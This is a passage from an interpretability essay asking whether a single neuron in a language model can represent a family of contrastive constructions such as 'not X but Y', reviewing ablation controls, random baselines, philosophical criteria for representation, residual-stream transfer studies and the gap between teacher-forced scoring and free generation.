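The usual remedy is to choose the neuron on one set of sentences and measure its effect on another. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) is a good example, though it studies directions in the residual stream instead of neurons. For each of four languages, it uses 350 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they contain a negation: 150 to find the direction, 100 for evaluation and 100 for the final test. No predicate occurs in more than one group, which matters because sentences with the same verb aren't fully independent. If "She plays not the violin" were in the first group and "He plays not the flute" in the last, a neuron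 that responded to "plays" could pass the test.

### Comparing with random neurons

Even on new sentences, a 0.066-nat increase in loss means little until the researcher knows how much removing other neurons would raise it. The usual control is to ablate randomly chosen neurons, but their average effect can mislead. Suppose that 195 of 200 random neurons have no effect when removed and the other five each raise the loss by 0.40 nats. The average increase is 0.01 nats, so the researcher's neuron has more than six times the average effect, even though five of the 200 random neurons have a far larger one. If the same proportion held in a model with 458,752 neurons, more than 11,000 would have a larger effect than the one the researcher singled out.

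A distribution like this is long-tailed, meaning most values are close together and a few are very far away. Its standard deviation is a poor unit for judging effects because it depends mostly on how many extreme values happen to be in the sample, and a small sample often has none. In this example, a random sample of 20 neurons would have a 60% chance of missing all the influential ones.

Ranking the chosen neuron among the random ones is better, but it takes many draws. With N random neurons, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), which occurs when the chosen neuron ranks first. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) zeroed sets of neurons associated with grammar and compared them with random sets drawn using five seeds. Five draws can give a rough estimate of the average damage from zeroing random sets, but ranking against them cannot give a p-value below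 1/6. The study also averaged its results over all the categories of BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences, so the average could hide an effect on one grammatical pattern.

The random neurons should also resemble the chosen one in other respects. Disabling a neuron that is active on the test sentences usually harms prediction more than disabling one that is mostly off, whatever their functions. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* therefore also used controls for which the intervention did similar damage to general prediction.

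### A test on neurons for Python constructs

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) reports an experiment in which random controls with a long tail affected what could be concluded. Its "constructs" are elements of Python's grammar, such as the `for` loop, and Python's built-in names, such as `len`, rather than constructions in the linguistic sense. The model, OpenCoder-1.5B, was trained largely on code and has 147,456 MLP neurons. Wilam zeroed thousands of these at a time, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of any single neuron.

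Wilam chose the neurons by their activations, using three sets of generated programs. For the `for` loop, set A contains real loops. Set B contains the token "for" in other places, such as comments, strings and variable names. Set C is ordinary code. Wilam recorded each neuron's activation at the token and calculated

response = (mean activation in A − mean activation in B) / the neuron's usual spread in C

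This is slightly simplified, because Wilam measured the usual spread separately for 20 kinds of position and rescaled each activation before averaging. A response of 2 means that the neuron's activation for real loops is higher than for the bare token by twice its usual spread. The carriers of a construct are the 5% of neurons (7,373) with the largest responses.

Some neurons will always be in the top 5%, even if nothing in the model is related to the construct, so Wilam used several checks. One was to shuffle the labels A and B. For each of the 31 constructs in this check, the overall response with the real labels was at least seven times the 95th percentile of the responses with shuffled labels. Wilam also generated the programs twice, keeping the basic shape of each construct and changing the code around it. In the fully trained model, the two versions' sets of carriers for the `for` loop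 overlapped by 87%, compared with 5% expected by chance. In an untrained model with random weights, the typical overlap was still 28%, so some of the agreement comes from the test programs and the architecture rather than from anything the model learned.

The zeroing test covered the 16 constructs whose programs contained positions where the grammar fixes the next token, such as the colon Python requires after `try`. Wilam set each construct's carriers to zero, measured the rise in loss at these positions, and subtracted the average rise from zeroing 200 random sets of the same size. He repeated this at three points in training. The last column of the table comes from a separate comparison with 320 random sets.

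| Training tokens | Median extra loss (nats) | 95% interval | Constructs above the random average | Constructs above all 320 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 12 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| 83.9 billion | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 2.03 trillion | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

The carriers matter more than random neurons for these constructs as a group, and more so as training continues. Wilam tested this by counting the constructs for which the carriers' effect was above the random average, which gave p-values of 0.038, 0.002 and 0.002 at successive points in training. These values match a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give 0.077 for the earliest point, so the evidence there is weak.

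The results for individual constructs are much less clear. A few random sets contained neurons that the model depends on heavily, and the spread of the random results kept growing as Wilam drew more sets, so he didn't measure effects in units of that spread. Ranking against 320 random sets gives a smallest possible p-value of 1/321, which is just low enough to remain significant after correcting for 16 tests. By the end of training, eight constructs passed. For each of the other eight, at least one random set did as much damage as the carriers.

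The effects were also very uneven. Zeroing the carriers of `try` raised the loss by 5.95 nats more than zeroing a random set did, and for `lambda`, which defines a small unnamed function, the difference was 4.99 nats. The model's original loss on the correct token after `try` was only 0.088 nats, so an extra 5.95 nats lowers that token's typical probability from about 0.92 to about 0.002. These two constructs alone would add 0.68 nats to a mean over all 16, which is more than any of the three medians. Reporting the median keeps them from dominating the result, but it also hides that the effect of removal is very large for some constructs and very small for others.

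Some of this unevenness may come from the choice of carriers. For `try` and seven other compound statements, sets A and B differed in which other constructs appeared nearby, so their carriers may include neurons that respond to the surrounding code. The random sets matched the carriers only in number. Carriers tend to have unusual activations at these positions, so setting them to zero is a larger change than setting random neurons to zero. Wilam found that the extra loss at the end of training rose from 0.40 to 0.73 nats when he used a single usual spread for all kinds of position. He expected this because the simpler method also picks neurons whose activations are large only because of their position, and removing large activations raises the loss more.

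The experiment also provides some evidence about whether related constructs share neurons. The loop `for` and the `for` inside a comprehension, a compact way of building a list, share about a quarter of their carriers. This is five times the overlap expected by chance, but less than a third of the overlap between two measurements of the same loop. When Wilam grouped constructs by how many carriers they shared, the four kinds of comprehension formed a group, but larger grammatical categories, such as compound statements, did not. Similar form or meaning may therefore predict shared neurons in some families of constructs but not others. These results come from one model and one programming language, and the contrastive family might behave differently.

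### Two neurons in Gemma-2-2B

*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post about Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, reports two very different single-neuron effects. The work took about 20 hours, and its author calls it exploratory. It concerns facts, not grammar, but it shows how much the size of an effect depends on how the researcher found the neuron.

The author gave the model the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", for which it favours "Austin". With San Francisco in place of Dallas, it favours "Sacramento". To find neurons that could transfer the second answer to the first prompt, the author gave each one a score:

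predicted effect = (activation in the San Francisco prompt − activation in the Dallas prompt) × gradient

The gradient is how fast the logit of "Sacramento" minus that of "Austin" changes as the neuron's activation rises. The score therefore estimates the effect of activation patching. The estimate is accurate for small changes in activation and less accurate for large ones.

Neuron 270 in layer 19 scored by far the highest. The post's summary reports that patching this one neuron raised the logit of "Sacramento" by 5.7 and its probability from 0.07% to 15.4%, though "Austin" remained slightly ahead. However, the detailed account describes a patch at several token positions, in which this neuron accounted for roughly 70–80% of the predicted effect. If the measured effect was split the same way, the neuron's own share was between 4.0 and 4.6 logits, which is still very large for one neuron.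 But the author got this result after nine failed attempts and chose layer 19 on a hunch from earlier results, so the figure comes from a search over methods as well as neurons.

The author picked neuron 3428 in layer 18 because it had some of the largest negative activations, though it wasn't among the main contributors to "Austin". Ablating it reduced the lead of "Austin" over "Dallas" by 0.13 to 0.14 logits, but increased the lead over "Sacramento" and, slightly, over "Texas". This is possibly because the neuron promotes both capitals, so removing it lowers "Austin" and "Sacramento" together. Compared with "the", "Austin" gained a little when the author raised the activation by between 0.25 and 2, and lost when the author raised or lowered it by a large amount. Even for the same prompt, the sign of this neuron's effect depends on which word "Austin" is compared with and how much the activation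 is changed.

A reader objected that the large effects were unsurprising, because even if the neurons were random, one could find a small set with a large effect, especially by sorting them by gradient. The author replied that the ranking used the activation difference as well as the gradient. Many neurons with a high gradient had almost the same activation in both prompts, and patching them did not transfer the answer. The author was also surprised that the top-ranked neurons were easier to read, with activation peaks about twice as sharp as the average neuron's.

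The first part of this reply doesn't really answer the objection. Multiplying the gradient by the activation difference makes the score a better estimate of the patching effect, so a large effect at the top of the list becomes more likely. The same objection applies to the post's most impressive comparison, from a test on a different kind of prompt, where patching the top 100 neurons shifted the logit difference by 11.06, against 0.05 for random neurons. This shows that the ranking works, but the top neurons out of 239,616 should have a much larger effect than neurons picked at random.

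The second part of the reply is more interesting because the author ranked neurons by activation difference, not readability. But the two are related. Neurons with larger activation differences tended to have sharper peaks, with a correlation of 0.39, so the ranking would favour sharp peaks to some extent anyway. Sharpness also varied widely among the top 100, with a mean of 7.95 and a standard deviation of 11.62, so a few extreme neurons may account for much of the difference.

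The post includes stronger controls. Reversing the sign of the patched differences reversed the effect in all 12 runs, and patching at the wrong position weakened it. The neurons therefore probably do affect the answer to these prompts. Showing that they have a general role in recalling capitals would require testing the same neurons on new states and cities.

### Claims about whole construction families

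No published work appears to claim that a single neuron serves a whole family of constructions. *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons* (2024) comes fairly close. It used ablation and steering in GPT-2 XL and found specific neurons that corresponded to linguistic abilities the model displayed. It found no specialised neurons for matching the sounds of words to shapes, a task the model did poorly. One of the abilities with specific neurons was implicit causality, the way a verb suggests who caused an event. In "Anna frightened Beth because she", most people take "she" to be Anna, but with "admired" they take it to be Beth. However, implicit causality depends on the meanings of verbs and isn't a family of constructions with related forms.

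Other studies describe neurons with grammatical roles as parts of larger groups. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* identified 5,228 key neurons for grammatical categories such as noun and verb. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron that is active before forms of "be" in several languages. It belongs to a 500-node circuit for making a verb agree with its subject when another noun comes between them, and the study doesn't claim that the neuron handles agreement alone.

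*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that in the early and middle layers, attention carries information about "not" to the position of the word it negates, and that later layers play little part in processing the negation. If the same holds for the contrastive family, a late neuron that promotes "but" would probably depend on earlier components for information about the negation.

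## What would make a neuron a representation of a construction family?

Machine learning researchers often call any activation inside a network a representation. In that sense every neuron represents something, so saying that one represents the contrastive family would be trivial. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding contrasts this with a narrower sense from the philosophy of cognitive science, in which what a state represents helps explain how a system performs its task. Such an explanation implies that the system would have failed if the state had not represented what it did.

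### Information, use and error

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, list three criteria that mainstream philosophical theories set for saying that a pattern of activation represents a feature. They take the list from Harding:

- Information: the activation carries information about the feature.
- Use: the activation influences the model's behaviour in a way that is relevant to the task.
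- Misrepresentation: the activation can be wrong about the feature.

Harding presents these as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition, because philosophers disagree about the details.

A neuron carries information about contrast if knowing its activation makes it easier to tell whether a sentence contains one. A single value can't be informative by itself. Someone who learns that a neuron's activation is 3 also needs to know what values it takes in other sentences. Harding therefore measures information over many inputs. The tool is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict the feature from the activations. Its average loss on new inputs gives a lower bound:

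information ≥ uncertainty about the feature − average loss of the probe

Suppose that half of the test sentences contain a contrast, so the uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Suppose also that a neuron is active in 90% of the sentences with a contrast and in 1% of the others. A probe whose only input is whether the neuron is active can reach an average loss of 0.19 nats, so the neuron carries at least 0.50 nats of information about contrast.

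Carrying information about a construction is a weak requirement for representing it. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right equipment, an observer might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word in any meaningful sense. Similarly, a neuron's activation might differ between sentences with and without a contrast even if no later component uses the difference. Harding's test for use is to reduce the information about a feature while leaving other information in place. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using that information.

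The possibility of error matters because an explanation should also cover a model's failures. Harding's example is a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher could edit the activations to mark the word as a noun and check whether the model is then more likely to accept the sentence. A contrastive neuron could make a similar error on "Why not the violin", where the next token is probably a question mark. If the neuron is active there and makes "but" more likely, lowering its activation should improve the prediction.

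But it is often hard to tell an error from a correct response to a broader category, a difficulty known as the disjunction problem. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an internet forum, gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of the actress Halle Berry and also for an impersonator. The response to the impersonator is an error if the neuron represents Halle Berry, but correct if it represents "Halle Berry or an impersonator", and the neuron's activity fits both equally well.

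A neuron that is active after both "She plays not the violin" and "I'm not sure," raises the same problem. The speakers in the dialogue discuss a popular answer, that what a state represents depends on its function. A heart's function is to pump blood even when it fails to, and a network's activations may have the function that training optimised them for. A commenter rejects this and proposes that an activation is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions.

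The two answers probably agree about the contrastive neuron. Training rewards a model for predicting "but" wherever "but" comes next, whether or not the text draws a contrast, so on either view the neuron makes no error when it is active after "I'm not sure,". Its activity there is evidence that it represents something broader than contrast, such as negation that is likely to be followed by "but". Activity after "Why not the violin" would be an error on both views, because "but" is a bad prediction there. The neuron could occasionally make such errors and still represent contrast, but if they were frequent, its activity would carry little information about contrast.

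### Why a causal effect is not enough

A neuron can affect a prediction without carrying any information. Suppose its activation is 3 at every token of every text. Setting it to zero may well make "but" less likely, yet the activation can't indicate a contrast or anything else because it never varies. Mean ablation would avoid this particular mistake because the mean is also 3, so the prediction wouldn't change.

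Even if the activation varies with the construction, ablating the neuron also has to remove the relevant grammatical information, not just make the prediction worse. Harding gives an example that a reviewer suggested. After "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If ablation changes this to 50% each, the model has lost information about whether the subject is singular. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1% after ablation, the prediction is also worse, but the model still treats the subject as singular.

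A researcher studying the contrastive family should therefore check which words become more likely when ablating the neuron makes "but" less likely. If "rather" becomes more likely after "She plays not the violin", the model still predicts a correction, and the ablation has changed only the word that introduces it. If "and" or a full stop becomes more likely, the ablation may have affected the contrast itself.

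Harding's requirement to leave other information in place is difficult to meet for a single neuron. Its activation is one number, so changing it affects all the information it carries, such as whether a negation came earlier or whether a noun phrase has just ended. Harding mentions that this problem can be reduced by choosing inputs in which some of the correlated properties occur without the others. Here that means comparing sentences that draw a contrast with sentences that don't, where all of them contain a negation and a finished noun phrase.

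### Tests for a contrastive neuron

The table turns the criteria into tests and shows how an imaginary contrastive neuron could pass or fail each one.

| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | In ordinary text, the neuron is active almost only where there is a contrast. | It is active after most negations. |
| Coverage | It is active in all five members of the family. | It is active only in "not X but Y". |
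| Effect on every member | Removing it makes each member's key word less likely. | Removing it affects only "but". |
| Unseen words and members | The results hold for "She plays not the theremin" and for "less X than Y". | The results hold only for the nouns or members used to find the neuron. |
| Silence on lookalikes | It is inactive after "I'm not sure,". | It is as active there as in a real contrast. |
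| Transfer | Copying its activation into "She plays both the violin" makes the model treat the sentence as a contrast. | The copy changes nothing, or raises "but" and has no other effect. |

Selectivity has to be measured on ordinary text because contrasts are rare there. The imaginary neuron that is active in 90% of contrasts and 1% of other cases looks highly selective on a balanced test set, where 99% of its activity falls on contrasts. Suppose that only one position in 1,000 of ordinary text belongs to a contrast, and that the neuron's two rates stay the same. In 10,000 positions, it would be active at about 9 that belong to contrasts and about 100 that don't, so only about 8% of its activity would fall on contrasts.

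Some members of a family are also much better than others at exposing a neuron that responds to a string of words. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, studied four related constructions, as in "He doesn't like shrimp, let alone squid". They sampled 100 uses of each string from COCA, a corpus of American English, and counted how many were real instances:

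| String | Real instances of the construction |
|---|---|
| let alone | 100% |
| much less | 44% |
| not to mention | 38% |
| never mind | 31% |

A neuron that responded to the words "let alone" would appear perfectly selective for the construction, since the words hardly ever occur outside it. A neuron that responded to "much less" would also be active in many sentences like "John worked much less than Mary", so the test would show that it was responding to the words rather than the construction. Similarly, in the contrastive family, a researcher learns more from "not" followed by "but", which has many lookalikes, than from a phrase such as "not so much a violinist as", which has few.

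To affect every member of the family, a neuron would have to raise the probability of "but", "as", "not" and the second "it's", each in the right place. Its single output vector could promote all four words at once, leaving other components to determine which one fits, or it could carry a more general signal that later layers turn into the right word. A neuron in the last layer can do only the first, so a researcher looking for a neuron that affects the whole family might do better to search earlier layers.

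The most demanding test is to copy the neuron's activation from a member of the family into another sentence. If copying it into "She plays both the violin" raises only the probability of "but", the neuron may just promote that word. If the model now treated the sentence as a contrast, other predictions would have to change too. For example, once the sentence continues with "but the viola", the model should be more likely to infer that she doesn't play the violin. Copying should also work between members of the family. An activation from "She is not so much a violinist", where "as" is the likely continuation, should make "but" more likely in a sentence where "but" would complete the contrast.

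### Do models learn constructions at all?

Looking for a neuron that separates a construction from its lookalikes makes sense only if the model as a whole separates them. RoBERTa does separate the two kinds of "so ... that" sentence described earlier. Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, found that a cut-off of 0.78 on the probability of the hidden "so" put 272 of 277 sentences in the right group. At first 11 seemed misclassified, but on review the researchers judged that three of these had wrong labels and three were invalid. Correcting labels after seeing the model's errors can inflate a score, but even 11 errors would be few.

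They also measured how much the prediction of one word depended on another by hiding both. In "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom", the second "that" introduces the result of the excitement. In all 31 test sentences with more than one "that", the prediction of "so" depended most on the one introducing the result. RoBERTa's predictions therefore reflect more than the fact that "so" and "that" often occur together.

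Other tests used words that are unlikely to have appeared in the construction during training. The pattern in "day after day" has no fixed words but requires two identical nouns. When one noun was hidden and the word between them was "upon" or "after", RoBERTa generally predicted the right noun, even if the researchers had picked it at random. In their study of models trained on no more than 100 million words, Rozner and colleagues could check the training text. For phrases with "upon" that never occurred in it, the best of these models gave the hidden noun an average probability of 81%. The model could do this by copying the visible noun, but it would still have to detect that the pattern requires a copy.

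A model's probabilities are imperfect evidence of a construction. In "Alice went to the hardware store and bought a hammer", RoBERTa gives the hidden word "hardware" a probability of 0.92, probably because hardware stores sell hammers. Rozner and colleagues also found the opposite problem in "I saw my favorite band Green Day in concert", where hiding "band" hardly changes the prediction of the band's name because "concert" is enough to suggest it.

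The tests described so far mostly concern form, but a construction pairs a form with a meaning. Scivetti and colleagues tested 36 models on the meaning of "let alone" and its relatives. After "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", a model should favour "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" over the same sentence with "harder". A model could prefer "easier" from world knowledge alone, so they checked whether the preference was stronger with "let alone" than with "or" in its place. Some models with fewer than 400 million parameters were sensitive to the meaning, but those trained on roughly as much text as a person encounters in childhood failed every test of it.

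Models also learned the form earlier in training than the meaning. A neuron that affects only the key words might therefore contribute to a model's knowledge of the form but not of the meaning. A researcher could adapt this test to the contrastive family by ablating a neuron throughout "She plays not the violin but the viola" and checking whether the model still favours "viola" as the instrument she plays.

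Performance on the four constructions was highly correlated. This is consistent with a family that shares mechanisms, but it would also occur if four separate abilities happened to improve together. Distinguishing these possibilities requires intervening inside the model.

### Looking for shared structure in the residual stream

Few such interventions target single neurons. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of interpretability research on syntax, examined 140 papers on internal mechanisms and found that analysis at a global level, such as the residual stream, clearly dominates. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025), the most direct test of whether constructions share structure, also looked in the residual stream, for a direction that would work across seven constructions.

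In a filler-gap construction, a word or phrase (the filler) appears away from the place where the reader interprets it (the gap). In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end after "liked". In "I know that the man liked", the verb still needs an object, such as "him". Relative clauses have the same kind of gap, as do clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked".

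Boguraev and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction while the model's own weights stay fixed. Let b be the residual-stream vector from the sentence being changed, s the vector from a matched sentence, and a the learned direction, with length 1. The intervention is

new vector = b + (s · a − b · a) a

This replaces the part of b that lies along a with the corresponding part of s and leaves the rest of b unchanged. For example, if s · a is 2 and b · a is −1, the intervention adds 3a to b. Training adjusts a until the swap makes the model predict what fits s, such as a full stop instead of "him" after "liked".

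The method is a form of activation patching for a direction instead of a neuron, and it allows a strong version of the transfer test. Boguraev and colleagues learned directions from six of the constructions and applied them to the seventh. They used two controls. The first was subject-verb agreement, which relates words at a similar distance but involves no gap. The second used verbs that need an object, such as "liked", and verbs that don't, such as "ran". The words to predict were similar, but the sentences had no filler.

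In Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, the directions transferred to held-out constructions much better than to either control. But transfer was weaker when the filler changed from a person to a thing ("who" to "what"), even within the same construction. This difference plays no role in standard accounts of the grammar. Directions from one-clause sentences also worked poorly in parts of two-clause sentences.

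Transfer between constructions was uneven too. Directions learned from other constructions tended to transfer better to rare constructions than to frequent ones. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models develop robust mechanisms for common constructions and reuse them for similar rare ones. One exception was restrictive relative clauses. They were the most frequent of the seven constructions, but directions learned from them transferred poorly, possibly because they differ from the others in several grammatical respects. With only seven constructions, these explanations are tentative. If the contrastive family worked similarly, a neuron's effect might extend from "not X but Y" to a rarer, similar construction without extending to the whole family.

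In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) raise two objections to this kind of evidence. Different attention heads and MLP layers might produce similar vectors in the residual stream, so a shared direction doesn't prove a shared mechanism. DAS can also overfit to the words in the examples from which it learns its direction. When Kumon and Yanaka tested DAS on sentences with entirely new vocabulary, its results fluctuated considerably, whereas ordinary activation patching, which needs no training, gave consistent results.

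Kumon and Yanaka's own patching experiments nevertheless support the main conclusion about filler-gap constructions. A few attention heads in the middle layers of Pythia 1B carried the relevant information in all seven constructions. By contrast, words such as "any" and "ever" need a suitable context, such as a negation ("No student has ever lied"), a question or a conditional, and the model relied on different components for different kinds of context. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that this is because the model has to combine grammar with meaning in ways that vary by context.

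Linguists had good reasons to group both sets of constructions, but only one set showed a shared mechanism. The contrastive family may or may not have one. Like the contexts for "any", its members differ in both grammar and meaning, so a researcher can't assume they share a mechanism that a neuron could be part of.

Another recent study shows what a single neuron would leave out even if it passed every test. "She plays not the violin but the viola" and "She plays not the viola but the violin" contain the same words and the same construction, but they reject different instruments. If a model simply added up one vector for each word, the two sums would be identical. Cognitive scientists call the difficulty of connecting each element with its position the binding problem. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks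 solve it by combining a vector for each element (f) with a vector for its role (r):

representation = W (f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + ...) + b

The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. W and b rescale and shift the result. McCoy and colleagues found that vectors built this way closely approximated the representations in seven large language models. When they used the formula to move "clever" from subject adjective to object adjective in a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The method also worked for combinations of word and role that they had not used to fit the formula.

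These edits changed whole vectors, so they don't show what any individual neuron does. But they suggest how much information a representation of a particular contrast must contain. One neuron's activation might indicate that a contrast is under way, but it can't also specify which of thousands of possible things the speaker rejects and which one replaces it. Other parts of the vector would have to carry that information.

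### Strict and lenient uses of "represents"

A neuron like the one in the five-member example, which strongly affects only "not X but Y", fails several of the tests. Whether it represents the contrastive family depends on how strictly one defines "represents".

On the strict view, only a unit that passes all the tests represents the family. The claim then extends to untested sentences, and a single clear failure counts against it. But very few units may qualify. Even the directions in the filler-gap study would fail a standard that required equally strong transfer everywhere. Boguraev and colleagues ask how systematic a behaviour has to be to count as following a rule, and point out that the categories may be fuzzy in people too. If Goldberg is right that constructions are clusters of overlapping memory traces, the strict view may require more uniformity than the family has.

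On the lenient view, a neuron that contributes partially is part of a representation shared by many neurons. Millière and Buckner note that researchers have largely abandoned the idea of one cell per concept in favour of distributed representations. No single neuron in such a system should be expected to pass every test. Harding's account is also compatible with this view, because it treats evidence for representation as a matter of degree. How much evidence is enough depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

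The lenient view is weak because it can exclude almost nothing. Any neuron that promotes "but" contributes to "not X but Y", even if it promotes the word in every sentence. To make the claim testable, a researcher has to identify the rest of the group and show that the group passes the tests but performs worse on them without this neuron.

A direction learned with DAS could help measure how much a neuron contributes to a signal shared across the family. Suppose such a direction, a, transfers across the contrastive family, and the residual stream's component along a is 3 units higher in contrasts than in matched sentences. If the neuron's activation rises by 3 in a contrast and w_out · a is 0.1, the neuron directly contributes 0.3 units, a tenth of the difference. If w_out · a is zero, the neuron contributes nothing directly to the difference, even if it greatly raises the probability of "but".

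The next table compares what the two views predict with what a simpler hypothesis predicts, namely that the neuron just promotes "but".

| Experiment | Strict claim: the neuron represents the family | Lenient claim: the neuron belongs to a group that does | The neuron just promotes "but" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the neuron after "She is less a violinist" | "Than" becomes less likely. | No firm prediction for this neuron, but removing the whole group makes "than" less likely. | "Than" hardly changes. |
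| Remove it after "I'm not sure," | "But" hardly changes. | No firm prediction for this neuron, but removing the whole group hardly changes "but". | "But" becomes less likely. |
| Copy its activation from a contrast into "She plays both the violin" | The model treats the sentence as a contrast. | Copying the group has this effect, and the effect is weaker without this neuron. | "But" may become more likely, and little else changes. |

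The lenient claim makes no firm prediction about the neuron itself in the first two experiments, because a group can respond differently from any of its members. It is therefore compatible with more results, but less informative until someone has found the group. The simple hypothesis can be tested without finding a group. It already accounts for nearly all the figures in the five-member example, and a few sentences like "I'm not sure," could disprove it. If it passed those tests, calling the neuron part of the family's representation would not improve any prediction about what happens when a researcher removes the neuron.

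## Does an effect on prediction carry over to what the model writes?

Most of the measurements described so far use teacher forcing. The researcher supplies a finished text, and the model assigns a probability to each token based on the tokens before it, even where the model would have written something else. In free generation, the model continues from its own sampled words, so each choice affects all the later ones.

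This difference matters for a construction that spans many tokens. When the supplied text already reads "She plays not the violin", only "but" and the replacement are missing. A model writing freely has to produce "not" where it could have just named the viola, then choose an instrument to reject, and then write "but" and another instrument. Measuring the probability of "but" in supplied sentences tests only one of these steps, and the model may rarely write such sentences itself.

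### Opening and closing the construction

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model opens a contrast with "not" in 2% of the sentences it writes and then continues with "but" 90% of the time. The completed construction then appears in 0.02 × 0.90, or 1.80%, of its sentences. Now suppose that ablating a neuron lowers the log-odds of one of these two steps by 0.3, which multiplies the odds by 0.74.

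| Choice affected | Probability before | Probability after | Sentences with a completed construction | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing with "but" | 90% | 87.0% | 1.74% | 3% |
| Opening with "not" | 2% | 1.49% | 1.34% | 26% |

The same shift removes more than seven times as many constructions at the opening as at the closing word. For small shifts, the relative change in a probability p is roughly the shift multiplied by (1 − p). At the closing word, "but" is already nearly certain, so the change is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. At the opening it is 0.3 × 0.98, or 29%, slightly more than the exact figure. A neuron that clearly affects "but" under teacher forcing may therefore hardly change how often the model writes the construction, while a neuron that slightly raises the probability of "not" at the opening could change it a great deal.

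The balance varies among contrastive constructions. "It's not a violin" can stand as a complete sentence, so a second "it's" is probably less certain than "but" is after "She plays not the violin". If the closing probability were 50% instead of 90%, a shift of 0.3 at that word would cut completed constructions by 15%. In "X, not Y", the model has already written X when it reaches "not", and only Y remains.

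Researchers can also use teacher forcing to test the opening of a contrast, by measuring the probability of "not" wherever a contrast could begin in ordinary text, including the many places where none does. But "not" also begins plain negations, as in "She does not play", so making "not" less likely may just make the model write fewer of those. To see whether it also writes fewer contrasts, researchers have to let the model finish its sentences.

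In *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, an article for The Atlantic, Oremus (2026) reports a theory that several experts mentioned about why chatbots write so many contrasts. According to the theory, a model could follow "This is" with many direct descriptions, but "not just" is more likely and safer than any one of them. The model can then reject the obvious description before giving a more striking one. If the theory is right, a neuron that promotes "but" acts after the contrast has begun, which is too late to explain the overuse. Oremus found nobody who seemed to know the cause for certain.

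### When scoring and writing come apart

In one training experiment, a model improved at scoring contrasts in supplied texts but did not write fewer of them. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) tried to reduce the contrastive family in a model's Italian prose by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on 570 pairs of texts, one with an emphatic contrast and one without. Boggia used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred text, here the one without the contrast, relative to the other. The adapter learned to rank the training pairs well, but the density of contrasts in new writing rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words.

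A model can rank two supplied texts correctly without becoming likely to write either. Boggia had more success with an adapter trained to reproduce the plain texts directly, which cut the density from 75.4 to 1.7. These were pilot experiments without significance tests, so the small rise with the first adapter may be noise. That adapter's high ranking accuracy was measured on its training pairs, so it might have ranked new pairs less well.

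Neurons that researchers choose by their activity on supplied texts can also fail to have the intended effect when the model writes. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, looked for a neuron that would make a chatbot character more guarded. They ran written replies through Qwen3.5-4B and compared the activations, at first contrasting guarded replies with assistant-style ones. Pushing the neurons this identified either had little effect or made the character sound like a help desk. They then wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages, both in the character's voice. This comparison led them to neuron 7515 in layer 9, and pushing it did make the character's replies more distant.

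In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) selected the neurons in GPT-2 Medium whose activations best separated Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* from GPT-4's imitations of it. Surprisingly, zeroing 50 of these neurons while the model generated text raised a literary style score from 0.793 to 0.997. Enkhbayar concludes that neurons active on literary text may interfere with generating it.

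This is weak evidence. The score combined short words, sentence length and comma density, and the generated text came from three prompts. Zeroing one neuron lowered the score by 13%, zeroing two had almost no effect, and zeroing five lowered it again, which looks more like noise than a trend. The paper also gives the largest difference between Melville and the imitations as 1.4 standard deviations in one place and 3.12 in another.

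### Overuse is a matter of rate

A single sentence like "It's not a violin, it's a viola" is ordinary English. Overuse shows up only across many texts, when a model uses the construction more often than human writers do. To find out whether a neuron contributes to overuse, a researcher has to measure how often the construction appears in text that the model writes.

Oremus cites an estimate by researchers at Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, that "not just X but Y" is three times as common in AI writing as in human writing. A product manager at OpenAI acknowledged to him that ChatGPT uses such contrasts too often. Pangram looks for overused phrases by counting word sequences in large collections of human and AI documents. *Antislop* (2025) divides a pattern's frequency in a model's writing by its frequency in human text, using 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each model.

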